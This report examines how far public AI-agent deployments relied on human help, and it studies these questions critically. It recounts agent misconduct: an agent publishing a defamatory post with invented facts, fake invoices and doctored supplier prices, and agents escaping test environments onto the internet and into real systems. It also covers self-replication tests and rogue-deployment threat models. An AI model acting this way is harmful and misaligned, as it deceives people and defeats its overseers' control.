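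With about 88 agents per owner, Moltbook wasn't a population of independent agents. One person could silence dozens of them by switching off a computer. Many readers took the 17,000 owners as proof that people were behind the posts, but the ratio can also suggest that they weren't. An owner who spent an hour a day on 88 agents would have 41 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to write their posts.

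Wiz's other finding casts more doubt on claims about particular posts. A human could post as an agent by sending the site an ordinary web request, and the site could not check whether an AI had written the post. The database also exposed the keys to every account, so anyone who found it could post as any agent, including the famous ones. Wiz's staff edited an existing post to show this was possible. Moltbook closed the holes within hours of Wiz's first message, but nobody knows who else had used them.

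*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* analyses 122,438 posts from those first days as the discourse of AI agents, on the grounds that only verified agents could post. Its counts of topics and replies still describe the site accurately, but it can't show what agents discuss on their own, because people wrote or directed an unknown share of the posts.

### Judging autonomy by rhythm

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure that share from posting times. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should do so at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents whenever they feel like it. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation:

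CoV = σ ÷ μ

Here μ is the average gap between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a CoV of 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give 1.35. Li classified only agents with at least five posts. Li left out comments because agents can also reply immediately when someone mentions them.

| CoV | How Li reads it | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
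| Below 0.5 | Running on a schedule | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Prompted by a human | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These 9,838 agents were 18% of the authors in the data. The rest had posted too rarely to classify, so the agents that Li considers human-prompted were just under 10% of the total. A blog post discussed below misreports the study as showing that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". The 54% is a share of the classified agents, not of activity, and the scheduled agents posted about twice as often as the irregular ones. It also refers to agents prompted by humans, not humans pretending to be agents.

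Li used an outage as the main check on the method. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and returned on February 3 with every agent's login cancelled, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasons that people who were actively prompting their agents would notice first. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall.

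This would be a clever test if the details held together, but several don't:

- **The length.** Li calls it a 44-hour outage, but the start and end times given in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.
- **The silence.** Li also counts 101 comments by four very active accounts on February 2, when the site was supposedly down.
- **The explanation.** In one passage, scheduled agents came back late because their owners had to reconnect them. In another, they came back early because they needed no reconnecting.

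The outage also distorts the measure it is meant to confirm. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, 31 times in all, with the outage partway through, has 29 gaps of four hours and one of 68. Its average gap is 6.1 hours and the standard deviation is 11.5, so its CoV is 1.9, and Li's method would label this perfectly regular agent as human-prompted. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. Agents that posted before and after the outage, as many of the early returners presumably did, would look irregular for that reason alone.

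Li's figures fit this suspicion. In three-day windows after the restart, which contain no outage, 48% and then 39% of agents looked scheduled, far above the 15.3% for the full two weeks. Li attributes the difference to window length, because agents can look regular over a short period but not over a longer one. Both effects probably contribute, and recalculating the shares without the outage gap would show how much each matters.

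A scheduled agent can also have an uneven rhythm simply because it may not post every time it wakes. If it posts with probability p on each waking, independently of the last, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its wakings scores 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. To count as scheduled, it would have to post on at least three wakings in four. Lewis adds that mentions, rate limits, a closed laptop or an exhausted model budget can also break up the rhythm. On this view, irregular posting doesn't show that a human is involved, although regular posting can show that a machine is. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents posted irregularly but too fast for a person.

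Errors in the other direction are possible too. If a person schedules a script to post an advertisement every four hours, it will be classified as autonomous. Li acknowledges this, and also that the study had no posts whose origin was known for certain. Posting rhythm was not related to the content of the posts or the type of owner account, so no independent evidence supports the classification. Li also writes that the study took under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

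The study's most quoted conclusion is that people were behind Moltbook's viral episodes, such as agents claiming to be conscious or founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Li looked up the first account to mention each of six themes and found that none was clearly scheduled. But only four of those accounts had posted enough to classify. Four agents drawn at random from Li's table would have about a 51% chance of including none from the scheduled group. Talk of most themes fell sharply after the restart, but posts about "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own suggestions, fell sharply too, so a fall doesn't prove that people had been prompting a theme. The owner of the agent involved in Crustafarianism said that it had founded the religion while the owner slept.

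That last detail comes from *Best Of Moltbook*, which Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in Moltbook's first days. Owners could tell an agent to post whatever it liked, give it a topic or hand it the exact text. But the post makes the best-known argument on the other side, which is that people can't have written everything because too many comments were arriving too quickly. Alexander also sent his own agent to the site, and it wrote much the same sort of thing as the others.

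Software must have written nearly all of the comments. On the busiest day in early February, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million, or 25 a second. Spread over 17,000 owners, that would be about 129 comments per owner that day. Half of all posts that got a comment got their first within 55 seconds.

A person can still be in charge of what accounts post without writing the comments. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's first sample, nearly all on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was probably running all four with a script. *Best Of Moltbook* also warns that any particularly interesting post might have begun with a human.

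The two arguments are therefore compatible. The volume of posts shows that machines wrote the text, and the timing can show, with many errors, whether a timer or something else triggered a post. Neither shows who chose the subject; that would require the owners' prompts and configuration files. Researchers who run their own agents could at least measure the errors. For example, the team that ran agents every 20 minutes knows which sessions a timer started and which a person restarted, so it could test Li's formula on those agents' posts.

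If Li's first account of the reset is right, agents needed their owners' help to regain access after the logins were cancelled, whatever their posting pattern. Of 629 agents that had seemed to post on a schedule in the early data, 474 posted nothing in the later period. Li suspects that their owners had been experimenting and lost interest.

### MJ Rathbun and the operator who said "dont ask me"

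In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun got into trouble partly because its operator did so little upkeep.

The agent had offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts.

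The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, quotes the statement at length. The operator had set up the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and switched it between models from several companies. The operator told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. It was also told to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for nearly everything, including checking for replies.

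The operator said that from then on they sent "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They typically asked what code the agent had fixed or whether the blog had any updates. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running. The operator's statement came six days after the attack.

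The agent's code request, its attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, apparently with a few short messages from a human, which looks impressive by the measures in earlier sections. The agent had been bringing comments to its operator, as one would want when an agent meets an angry or disappointed stranger. The operator told it to stop doing this, which trained nobody and repaired nothing, but removed an informal approval gate. In the AI Village, staff added a gate after agents had sent false claims to strangers. Rathbun's operator had none, and read the attack only after it was public.

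The operator did steer the agent in one important way, through its SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh found the rest of the file remarkably tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. It isn't certain who wrote the two quoted lines. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. If the agent added it, reading this one short file every few days might have been enough to catch the change.

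All of this depends on the word of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", where the context suggests a missing "not". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Some evidence supports the first explanation. The posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, their style and apostrophes differ from the operator's, and the agent apologised, which a troll would have had little reason to do. However, no one outside has seen the messages between the operator and the agent.

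Those odds seem reasonable, and a log of the messages would change them more than further study of the prose would. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, the site where the agent had offered its code, to keep the account as a public record. The agent has since stopped posting on GitHub.

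## What happens when the human help is withdrawn

MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent very little help, but nobody ran a second copy with more help, so it is hard to know how much difference help would have made. Measuring that difference requires a removal test, which compares runs with and without one kind of help while keeping everything else the same.

A count of interventions can't replace this, because it shows how often people acted but not what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose Marta had also sent her agent an encouraging message every morning for nine weeks. Her count would have risen from 2 to 65, but the newsletter would probably still have depended on only the original two interventions.

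Hardly anyone has run a controlled test of withdrawing human help from a public deployment. Operators have withdrawn some kinds of help, but usually while several other things were changing.

### Two fundraisers, a year apart

The AI Village has come closest to running the same project twice. In spring 2025, with viewers in the chat, its agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that four agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, so they raised $1,984 in about 240 agent-hours, or about $8.27 per agent-hour.

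In April 2026, AI Digest set a similar goal for much stronger models, with the chat closed to viewers. The models raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders from 17 donors. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says the aim was to run them for a similar number of hours. If they also used 240 agent-hours, they raised about $2.13 per agent-hour.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four at a time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | Newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
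| Viewers | Could write in the chat | Could not write in the chat, though one still reached the agents |
| Messages to strangers | No approval needed | Staff had to approve them |
| Promotion | Twitter, a press release and a forum post | Mostly aimed at other AIs |
| Staff steering | Urged agents to stop writing documents | Corrected the target and urged agents to be more creative |

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were following. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025. By 2026 people were using AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty.

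The approval gate is another complication, because AI Digest added this restriction separately from taking away a source of help. According to a Claude-written summary from AI Digest, approvals were slow and a bug in the new request tool lost a whole day's requests. Staff fixed the bug the next day. Without the gate, the agents could have reached more potential donors, though the emails of late 2025 suggest they might have misled some of them.

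The newer agents also wasted much of their effort because they kept advertising to agents outside the Village, with whom they had just spent a week interacting. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. According to the summary, the agents turned to human audiences after someone criticised this.

Tekofsky says the 2026 fundraiser showed the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities", but people were still helping. The agents were celebrating because they thought the previous year's total was $232, the amount on one donation page. Adam gave them the real figure when they had raised $300. Without his correction, they would have had little reason to think they were behind.

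A viewer called Minuteandone also found a way to reach the agents. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. The same viewer spotted broken links, suggested making a game and objected to a misleading thank-you letter generator. AI Digest's summary compares Minuteandone to a one-person quality-control department. Closing the chat therefore reduced viewers' help but didn't remove it.

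The comparison involves too many differences to show how much viewers' help in the chat mattered. Viewers in 2025 also hindered the agents at times, getting them to watch cat videos and give maths lessons in Spanish. Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment and doesn't treat the result as evidence that older models were better at fundraising. Still, the comparison suggests that better models didn't make up for the loss of an interested public. The $8.27 per agent-hour therefore seems to reflect people's curiosity at least as much as the agents' skill.

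### Results without viewers in the chat

AI Digest's review of 2025 lists three things the agents achieved while the chat was closed: $200 in merchandise sales, 39 participants in an experiment and 98 newsletter subscribers. This report has already described how staff helped with these. It is harder to tell how much the results depended on the agents' audience.

The $200 is the weakest of the three results as evidence of what the agents could do with the chat closed, because the chat was open for the first half of the contest. The agents recruited 39 participants for their experiment, but it had no control condition, so it showed little beyond their ability to recruit people. Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter gained its 98 subscribers in one week but had only 106 when Tekofsky wrote the review, so growth had slowed sharply after the goal ended.

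Tekofsky doesn't estimate what share of the buyers and readers were already Village viewers. Buying a T-shirt because an AI designed it isn't help in the same way that solving a CAPTCHA is, but an agent without fans would have to find buyers some other way.

Andon Labs tried something closer to that in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three recent models each started five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that the rules allowed no human help or unsolicited messages. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total before computing costs. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude Fable 5.2. Every buyer came through Google ads, so these agents had to pay for attention that the Village's agents got largely free.

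GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money, an average of $89 per business, mostly because it did little. According to Faisal, it sold nothing, wouldn't agree to websites' terms for its businesses, and asked for a human's help 21 times. Those requests are useful evidence because they record what the agent thought it couldn't do alone.

Agents with fewer restrictions did worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven agents $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and most had chosen to sleep for most of the time, one for over 40 hours straight. People at the company still had to void the invoices and disable the email accounts.

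Three days is a short time to start a business, and human founders might also have earned nothing. Neither trial included a matching group of agents that could get human help, so the results don't show how much better the agents would have done with it.

### Two rescues of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Village's record also includes one agent that got into similar trouble twice and received help from a different source each time.

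During the merchandise contest in summer 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded each failure in its notes as a system fault, which may have led it to expect more faults. It concluded that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Staff fixed its computer and talked to it until it was calmer.

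In 2026 Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary working through its computer. This time, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, staff asked the other agents to help. The agents could talk to Gemini in the chat and, if it asked, take over its computer.

The exchange lasted nine minutes and began with Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 suggesting that Gemini 2.5 might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over the computer without being asked. Gemini 2.5 then proposed dismantling its own firewall, and two GPT models strongly advised against it. When several agents were pressing Gemini 2.5 at once, Opus 4.8 suggested that they stop and wait for an answer. Gemini 2.5 next proposed using an outdated firewall program to prove its case, and the others talked it out of that too. It then found that everything worked.

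The correction was in Gemini's notes at the end of the day and was still there a week later. Gemini went back to work on the Village's goals but was no better at them. It now blamed its misclicks on bugs instead of an enemy.

Counting only these rescues, Gemini needed help twice in more than 1,427 hours, or about once every 700 hours. That low rate doesn't reflect how much each rescue mattered to whether Gemini pursued its goals at all. But the second rescue had hardly any effect on what Gemini produced afterwards. Anyone running a removal test therefore has to specify in advance what it will measure.

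The second rescue is good evidence that agents can take over some human steering, but people noticed the problem, chose the moment, asked for help and made the takeover possible. AI Village's account doesn't mention another agent starting a rescue unprompted. Nobody left a second copy of Gemini alone for comparison, so the delusion may have faded without help.

AI Digest has tested the value of other agents more directly by giving some Village goals to a single agent. Tekofsky reports that the single agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. The agents don't usually seem to need one another, even if Gemini did on that day.

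### Simulated shops with no one to ask

In a simulation, researchers can withdraw human help completely and repeat the run. Andon Labs built one before it set up Claudius's shop. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and instruct a second agent that handled the stock. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

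Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the supplier's delivery date, before the goods had arrived. The agent then tended to decide that something had gone badly wrong, where a person would have waited a few hours or checked again.

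In one run, Claude announced that it had closed the business, then noticed that its account was still being charged the $2 fee and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. One message explaining the delivery might well have saved the run.

Frequent help can fail, as it did with OpenAI's o3-mini. After a similar mistake, the model began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and it continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Whenever an agent failed to use a tool, the scaffold told it, "Continue on your mission by using your tools." Presumably about half of the 1,300 messages were this reminder, so o3-mini received some 650 reminders without going back to calling its tools.

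Recoveries were rare. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure early in the run and stopped doing useful work. It began selling again more than 800 messages later, after inferring from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived.

Running out of context doesn't explain most of these breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its visible history reached the limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the history reached the limit and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

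Newer models last much longer. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The agent's instructions state that it will get no further help. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

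The agents' conduct is less reassuring. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid its old supplier, lowered them by about a fifth, and presented them to a new supplier as the real ones. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. These agents could keep a simulated shop going for a year without a person, but a real owner would have reason to check their emails. An approval gate may therefore still be useful once an agent no longer needs help to stay in business.

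A larger simulation had more mixed results. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs, three for each of five models, ended with more than the starting capital, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple program that reordered stock by fixed rules. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start. Shi and colleagues caution that conditions in the simulation also changed, so the slowdown may not be the agents' fault.

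One of their examples resembles the corrections that Village staff had to repeat. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units were left in the warehouse. After the simulator rejected the requests, the model sent the three units to one site. Five days later, it repeated the mistake, making the same four requests and having to correct them in the same way.

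Agents may also behave differently because they recognise that they are in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions, placed only small orders, and finished twelfth. Real deployments don't fully avoid this problem, since Gemini 3 Pro also called its surroundings in the Village a "simulation".

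The simulations mostly test judgement. The simulated shops have no real web accounts for a provider to suspend, and the researchers supply the computing. Running one of these shops for a year shows that a model can work without human guidance, but not that it could restore its own server.

### Agents without a task and agents with old notes

Setting goals is another kind of help that an operator can withdraw. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each and told them they could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the scaffold called the model again with its earlier output, so the agent didn't have to restart itself. The agent could keep notes and write to a human operator, who answered only when asked.

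All 18 agents found something to do. Seven took on projects, and one of them designed an algorithm inspired by ants. Four ran experiments on their own behaviour, and seven developed philosophical ideas about their own nature, much as Claudius and Seymour did in their overnight chats. What an agent did depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in every run.

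The agents also differed in how often they messaged the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, and o3 sent 0.7. The replies could affect what an agent did next. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator explained that it was there to explore freely and had to set its own goals. Runs with nobody answering would show how much such replies contributed. Ten cycles are also too few to show whether an agent would still be busy after a month.

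Longer runs bring problems with memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested agents in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. They use "aging" to mean a loss of reliability after deployment, even when the model itself hasn't changed. They distinguish four causes:

- **Compression:** the agent loses details each time it shortens its notes.
- **Interference:** similar notes pile up, and the agent finds the wrong one.
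- **Revision:** a fact changes, but the agent goes on using the old version.
- **Maintenance:** someone changes the system, for example by replacing the model, and the agent loses facts it had kept.

Accuracy generally fell as sessions accumulated, though the rate depended on the memory system. Agents could still give fluent answers after losing the fact they needed, so an operator might not notice the decline. Agents did especially badly on questions about a series of changes, such as how many times a budget had been revised, even when they could see the full history.

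Zhu and colleagues change one part at a time, which makes their method useful for removal tests. To study a model swap, they compare two runs that match except for the swap. To find out why an agent gives a wrong answer, they test it first with its own memory, then with a perfect search of that memory, and finally with the relevant passages from the original history. If accuracy were 50%, 60% and 90%, poor searching would account for 10 points of the shortfall and poor note-taking for 30. The agent would make the remaining errors even with the right information.

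They don't test human help, but an operator could use the same approach to do so. If an agent performed well only when a person pointed it to the right note, better search software might replace that person. Better search wouldn't help if the fact had never been recorded in the notes.

### A design for a proper test

A proper test would start with several copies of one agent, all with the same model, scaffold, notes, money and goal. They would run during the same weeks, so that novelty and news affected them equally. One group would get all the usual help, with staff following written rules about when to step in. Each of the other groups would lose one kind of help.

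| Help removed | How to remove it | Sign that the agent needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Send no messages after the first goal | It acts on a false belief or abandons the goal, and doesn't recover |
| Technical repair | Leave crashes and broken tools alone | Its loop stays stopped, or it can't work around the fault |
| Provisioning | Stop renewing accounts, credit and passwords | It loses a service and can't replace it |
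| Approval gate | Remove the rule along with the reviewer | It sends false or harmful messages, or loses its accounts |
| Viewers' help | Close every route to the agent, including comments and email | It stays stuck on problems that viewers used to solve |
| Automated upkeep | Turn off one device, such as the reminder to continue | It goes idle |

The copies would need separate accounts and separate customers, or one could spoil another's results. Tests without an approval gate should use simulated recipients so that real people don't receive false invoices.

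Each group needs several runs, because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose three runs have steering and three don't, and only the three without it fail. If steering made no difference, all three failures would land in the group without it by chance one time in 20. With five runs in each group and all five failures in the group without steering, the chance is one in 252.

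For each failure, the log should record what broke, when, whether the agent noticed, what it tried and whether it recovered. It should also include requests for help that staff refused, like Astra's 21. The run should then continue until the agent stops for good. The operator has to define in advance what counts as stopping for good, for example 14 days without any useful action, and the limit has to be generous. A cutoff of 500 messages would have counted Gemini 2.0 Flash as finished even though it made sales later.

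The test should measure what an agent gets done as well as how long it lasts, since an idle agent may outlast a working one. Once an agent has stopped, staff could restore the missing help and see whether it starts again. If it restarts when given a new password, the password was probably the problem. If it doesn't, something else had failed as well.

An experiment with six groups, each missing one kind of help, and a seventh group with all of it would take 35 runs at five per group. AI Digest spent roughly $670 per agent each month in mid-2026, so running all 35 for a month would cost about $23,000, plus the staff's time. Some agents would probably still be working at the end of the month, and those runs would have to continue.

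## What the record implies for an agent with no human keeper

Nobody has published a test of how an agent would manage without an operator, so anyone studying the question has to work from deployments in which people were always on hand. It matters most to researchers who fear that an AI could obtain computing power, pay for it and keep running with nobody able to switch it off. If it could also copy itself to new machines, stopping one copy wouldn't stop the rest.

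### What tests of self-replication have found

In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues call uncontrollable replication of this kind a critical safety risk. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits replication into tasks such as getting computing power or money, copying a model onto a new machine and keeping access to that machine. Models attempt the tasks in a sealed environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for five leading models from the third quarter of 2025. They did best at getting computing power and money, and struggled with copying and with keeping access.

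Newer models are better at copying themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a success rate of 0% for GPT-5 and 33% for the later GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, also reached 33%. The Qwen result matters for survival because a company can cut off an agent that rents its model, as Anthropic did to Claude Fable 5 in the Village, but it can't cut off an agent that runs its own copy. The tests measured whether models could make copies, but not whether a copy would keep running for a month.

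METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a version of the threat that begins inside an AI company. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. Agents hidden inside a company would have a big advantage over Marta's newsletter agent, because the company would already be paying for the machines and employing engineers to maintain them.

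According to AISI, a model that can't do all the tasks in its tests probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can do them all might still fail at the full process. Public deployments have run for weeks or months in the real world, but somebody was looking after the agent the whole time, so they don't show how it would do alone.

### The jobs a keeper does

An unattended agent would have to do at least the following for itself.

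| Job | Who did it in the public deployments | Did any deployment test the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for computing | Operators and owners | Hardly; agents ran on after their businesses had lost their money |
| Keep accounts and credentials alive | Mostly staff and owners | Partly; agents opened some accounts, but people usually supplied the identity behind them |
| Repair its software | Staff, developers and the scaffold | Partly; agents fixed some faults while running, but can't act once their loop has stopped |
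| Clear false beliefs from its memory | Staff, viewers, customers and sometimes other agents | Yes, often by accident |
| Renew its aims | Operators, or a standing prompt | Partly; some agents chose their own goals, with the scaffold prompting them to go on |

*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, an essay about how self-sustaining agents might spread, argues that the simplest way for an agent to keep running without human intervention is to buy tokens from a model's provider. The deployment that comes closest to testing this is *OpenLife*. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a budget, a memory and no assigned task, and ran them for about twelve weeks up to mid-June 2026. Every call to the model used up some of an agent's budget, and running out counted as death.

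One of the six, sami, published its accounts on a blog. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports a budget of $30 a day and income from a single job, building a bot for a client in sami's second week. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it is probably the budget rather than actual bills. At $30 a day, the $50 would have kept sami running for only 40 hours.

In an earlier post, sami had described harsher terms: after thirty days, "earn your own living or die". On day 79 it was still running on $30 a day, so its keepers evidently didn't enforce the deadline. Claudius's shop at the *Wall Street Journal* also survived because its bankruptcy rule wasn't enforced.

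Keeping accounts open was almost as hard. All five of sami's attempts to find income failed within 40 days. One publishing site banned its account, a second suspended it and a third limited how often it could post. It got no work from two marketplaces for AI agents. It also had no bank account or identity document, and couldn't join freelance sites under its own name. Masumori and colleagues created accounts for their agents and argue that much of this help was needed because an agent can't obtain an identity, a wallet or legal standing on its own. They seem to be right about agents that follow the rules, since a more capable model wouldn't get a passport either. But a rogue agent might use somebody else's identity, and we can learn little from sami's failures about how long that would work.

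OpenLife's repairs show how easily a setting can use up an agent's money. At first a timer woke the agent every five minutes, even overnight. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agent set it. An agent with that control could presumably avoid the same waste, but people made the change that first stopped it. The agents could also build missing tools or ask a human for them, and a seventh agent applied changes to the code under human oversight. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they repaired failures during the run but don't say how many, so readers can't work out a rate or tell how many of the failures would have been fatal.

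The deployments have more thoroughly tested whether agents can correct their own false beliefs, because people were often slow to notice a mistake or couldn't talk the agent out of it. This happened in Claudius's identity crisis and in the Village's four-day search for a list that had never existed. These mistakes didn't stop the agents from running, but they would be much more dangerous to an agent that paid its own costs. At sami's rate, four wasted days would cost $120, more than twice sami's income for the whole period.

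OpenLife also gave its agents more freedom than most deployments do to find their own aims. The agents kept busy and changed their approach when something failed, for example by writing fewer, more personal posts after readers ignored or mocked their mass-produced ones. However, the scaffold included one process that suggested activities to the agent and another that prompted it with a reflective question. The researchers had also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. The agents' interest in staying alive therefore came partly from the design.

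Even sami's choice of name had some human help. Masumori and colleagues write that the agent chose the name after they changed the timer. sami wrote in its own post that its creator had first pointed out that it was using the framework's name and asked whether it wanted one of its own. The prompt was trivial, but it is the sort of steering that summaries leave out.

### How long agents lasted outside their test environments

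In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Nobody was trying to keep these agents going, so they seem to be better evidence of how agents fare without a keeper than a shop or the Village.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first trace to 12 May, when an agent left a note for others on an internal system. The system became an unauthorised message board, and on 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked the system out. Staff rebuilt it, wiping the message board, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July agents had set up a new board, and they continued until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to begin stopping the runs.

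The shutdown came 68 days after the first note and 11 days after the rebuild. OpenAI doesn't describe any single agent lasting the full 68 days. Its training and evaluation runs kept supplying new agents, which found what earlier ones had written. OpenAI also paid for the computing, repaired the system the agents had broken and restarted the evaluations. This was in effect upkeep, though the people doing it didn't know what they were sustaining.

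The agents also didn't have to withstand a determined effort to remove them. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Staff wiped the message board in July, but as a side effect of other repairs. The agents' quick return is worrying because it shows that they could re-establish lost connections, but it doesn't show that they could have continued once OpenAI stopped running them.

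Anthropic reported smaller cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its search of 141,006 evaluation runs found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest in April, which Anthropic identified on 23 and 24 July. The three-month gap shows how long incidents went unnoticed, but not how long an agent survived.

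In one run, the model realised that its target was real and stopped by itself. In another, the model uploaded a harmful file to a public site, whose security system removed the file after about an hour. In the other four, the model recognised that the systems were real but didn't stop for that reason, so those runs presumably continued until the evaluation ended. Anthropic reports that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

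Agents evidently can go unnoticed for weeks, which is a serious problem in itself. But when an unnoticed agent runs on a company's own machines, the company still pays to run it. These incidents fit METR's idea of a small rogue deployment much better than the feared scenario of an agent that supports itself.

### Four readings of the record

In nearly every public deployment, people paid the bills, supplied the accounts and made repairs. This doesn't show that the agents couldn't have done these things themselves, because nobody ever withdrew the help. If Marta always renewed her card a month early, the newsletter would run for years without anyone learning whether its agent could have dealt with an expired one.

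Failed attempts are better evidence. Sami tried to cover its own costs and earned about 2% of them, and all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' later trial lost money. These results support the narrower claim that agents in 2026 were bad at supporting themselves honestly in their first days or months. They provide little evidence about whether the Village's agents could renew a hosting plan, because AI Digest has always done it for them.

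People can wrongly conclude that an agent survived on its own when humans kept it running. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says the OpenLife researchers gave six agents $600 each and left them alone, and that only sami survived, by working like a freelancer. In fact the researchers were creating accounts and repairing failures. The money would also have run out, since $600 would last 20 days at sami's rate of spending, and its earnings by day 79 would have covered less than two more. When sami submitted a paper about its own life to a conference, the reviewers objected that other people funded its budget. In samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, the agent accepts that they were right.

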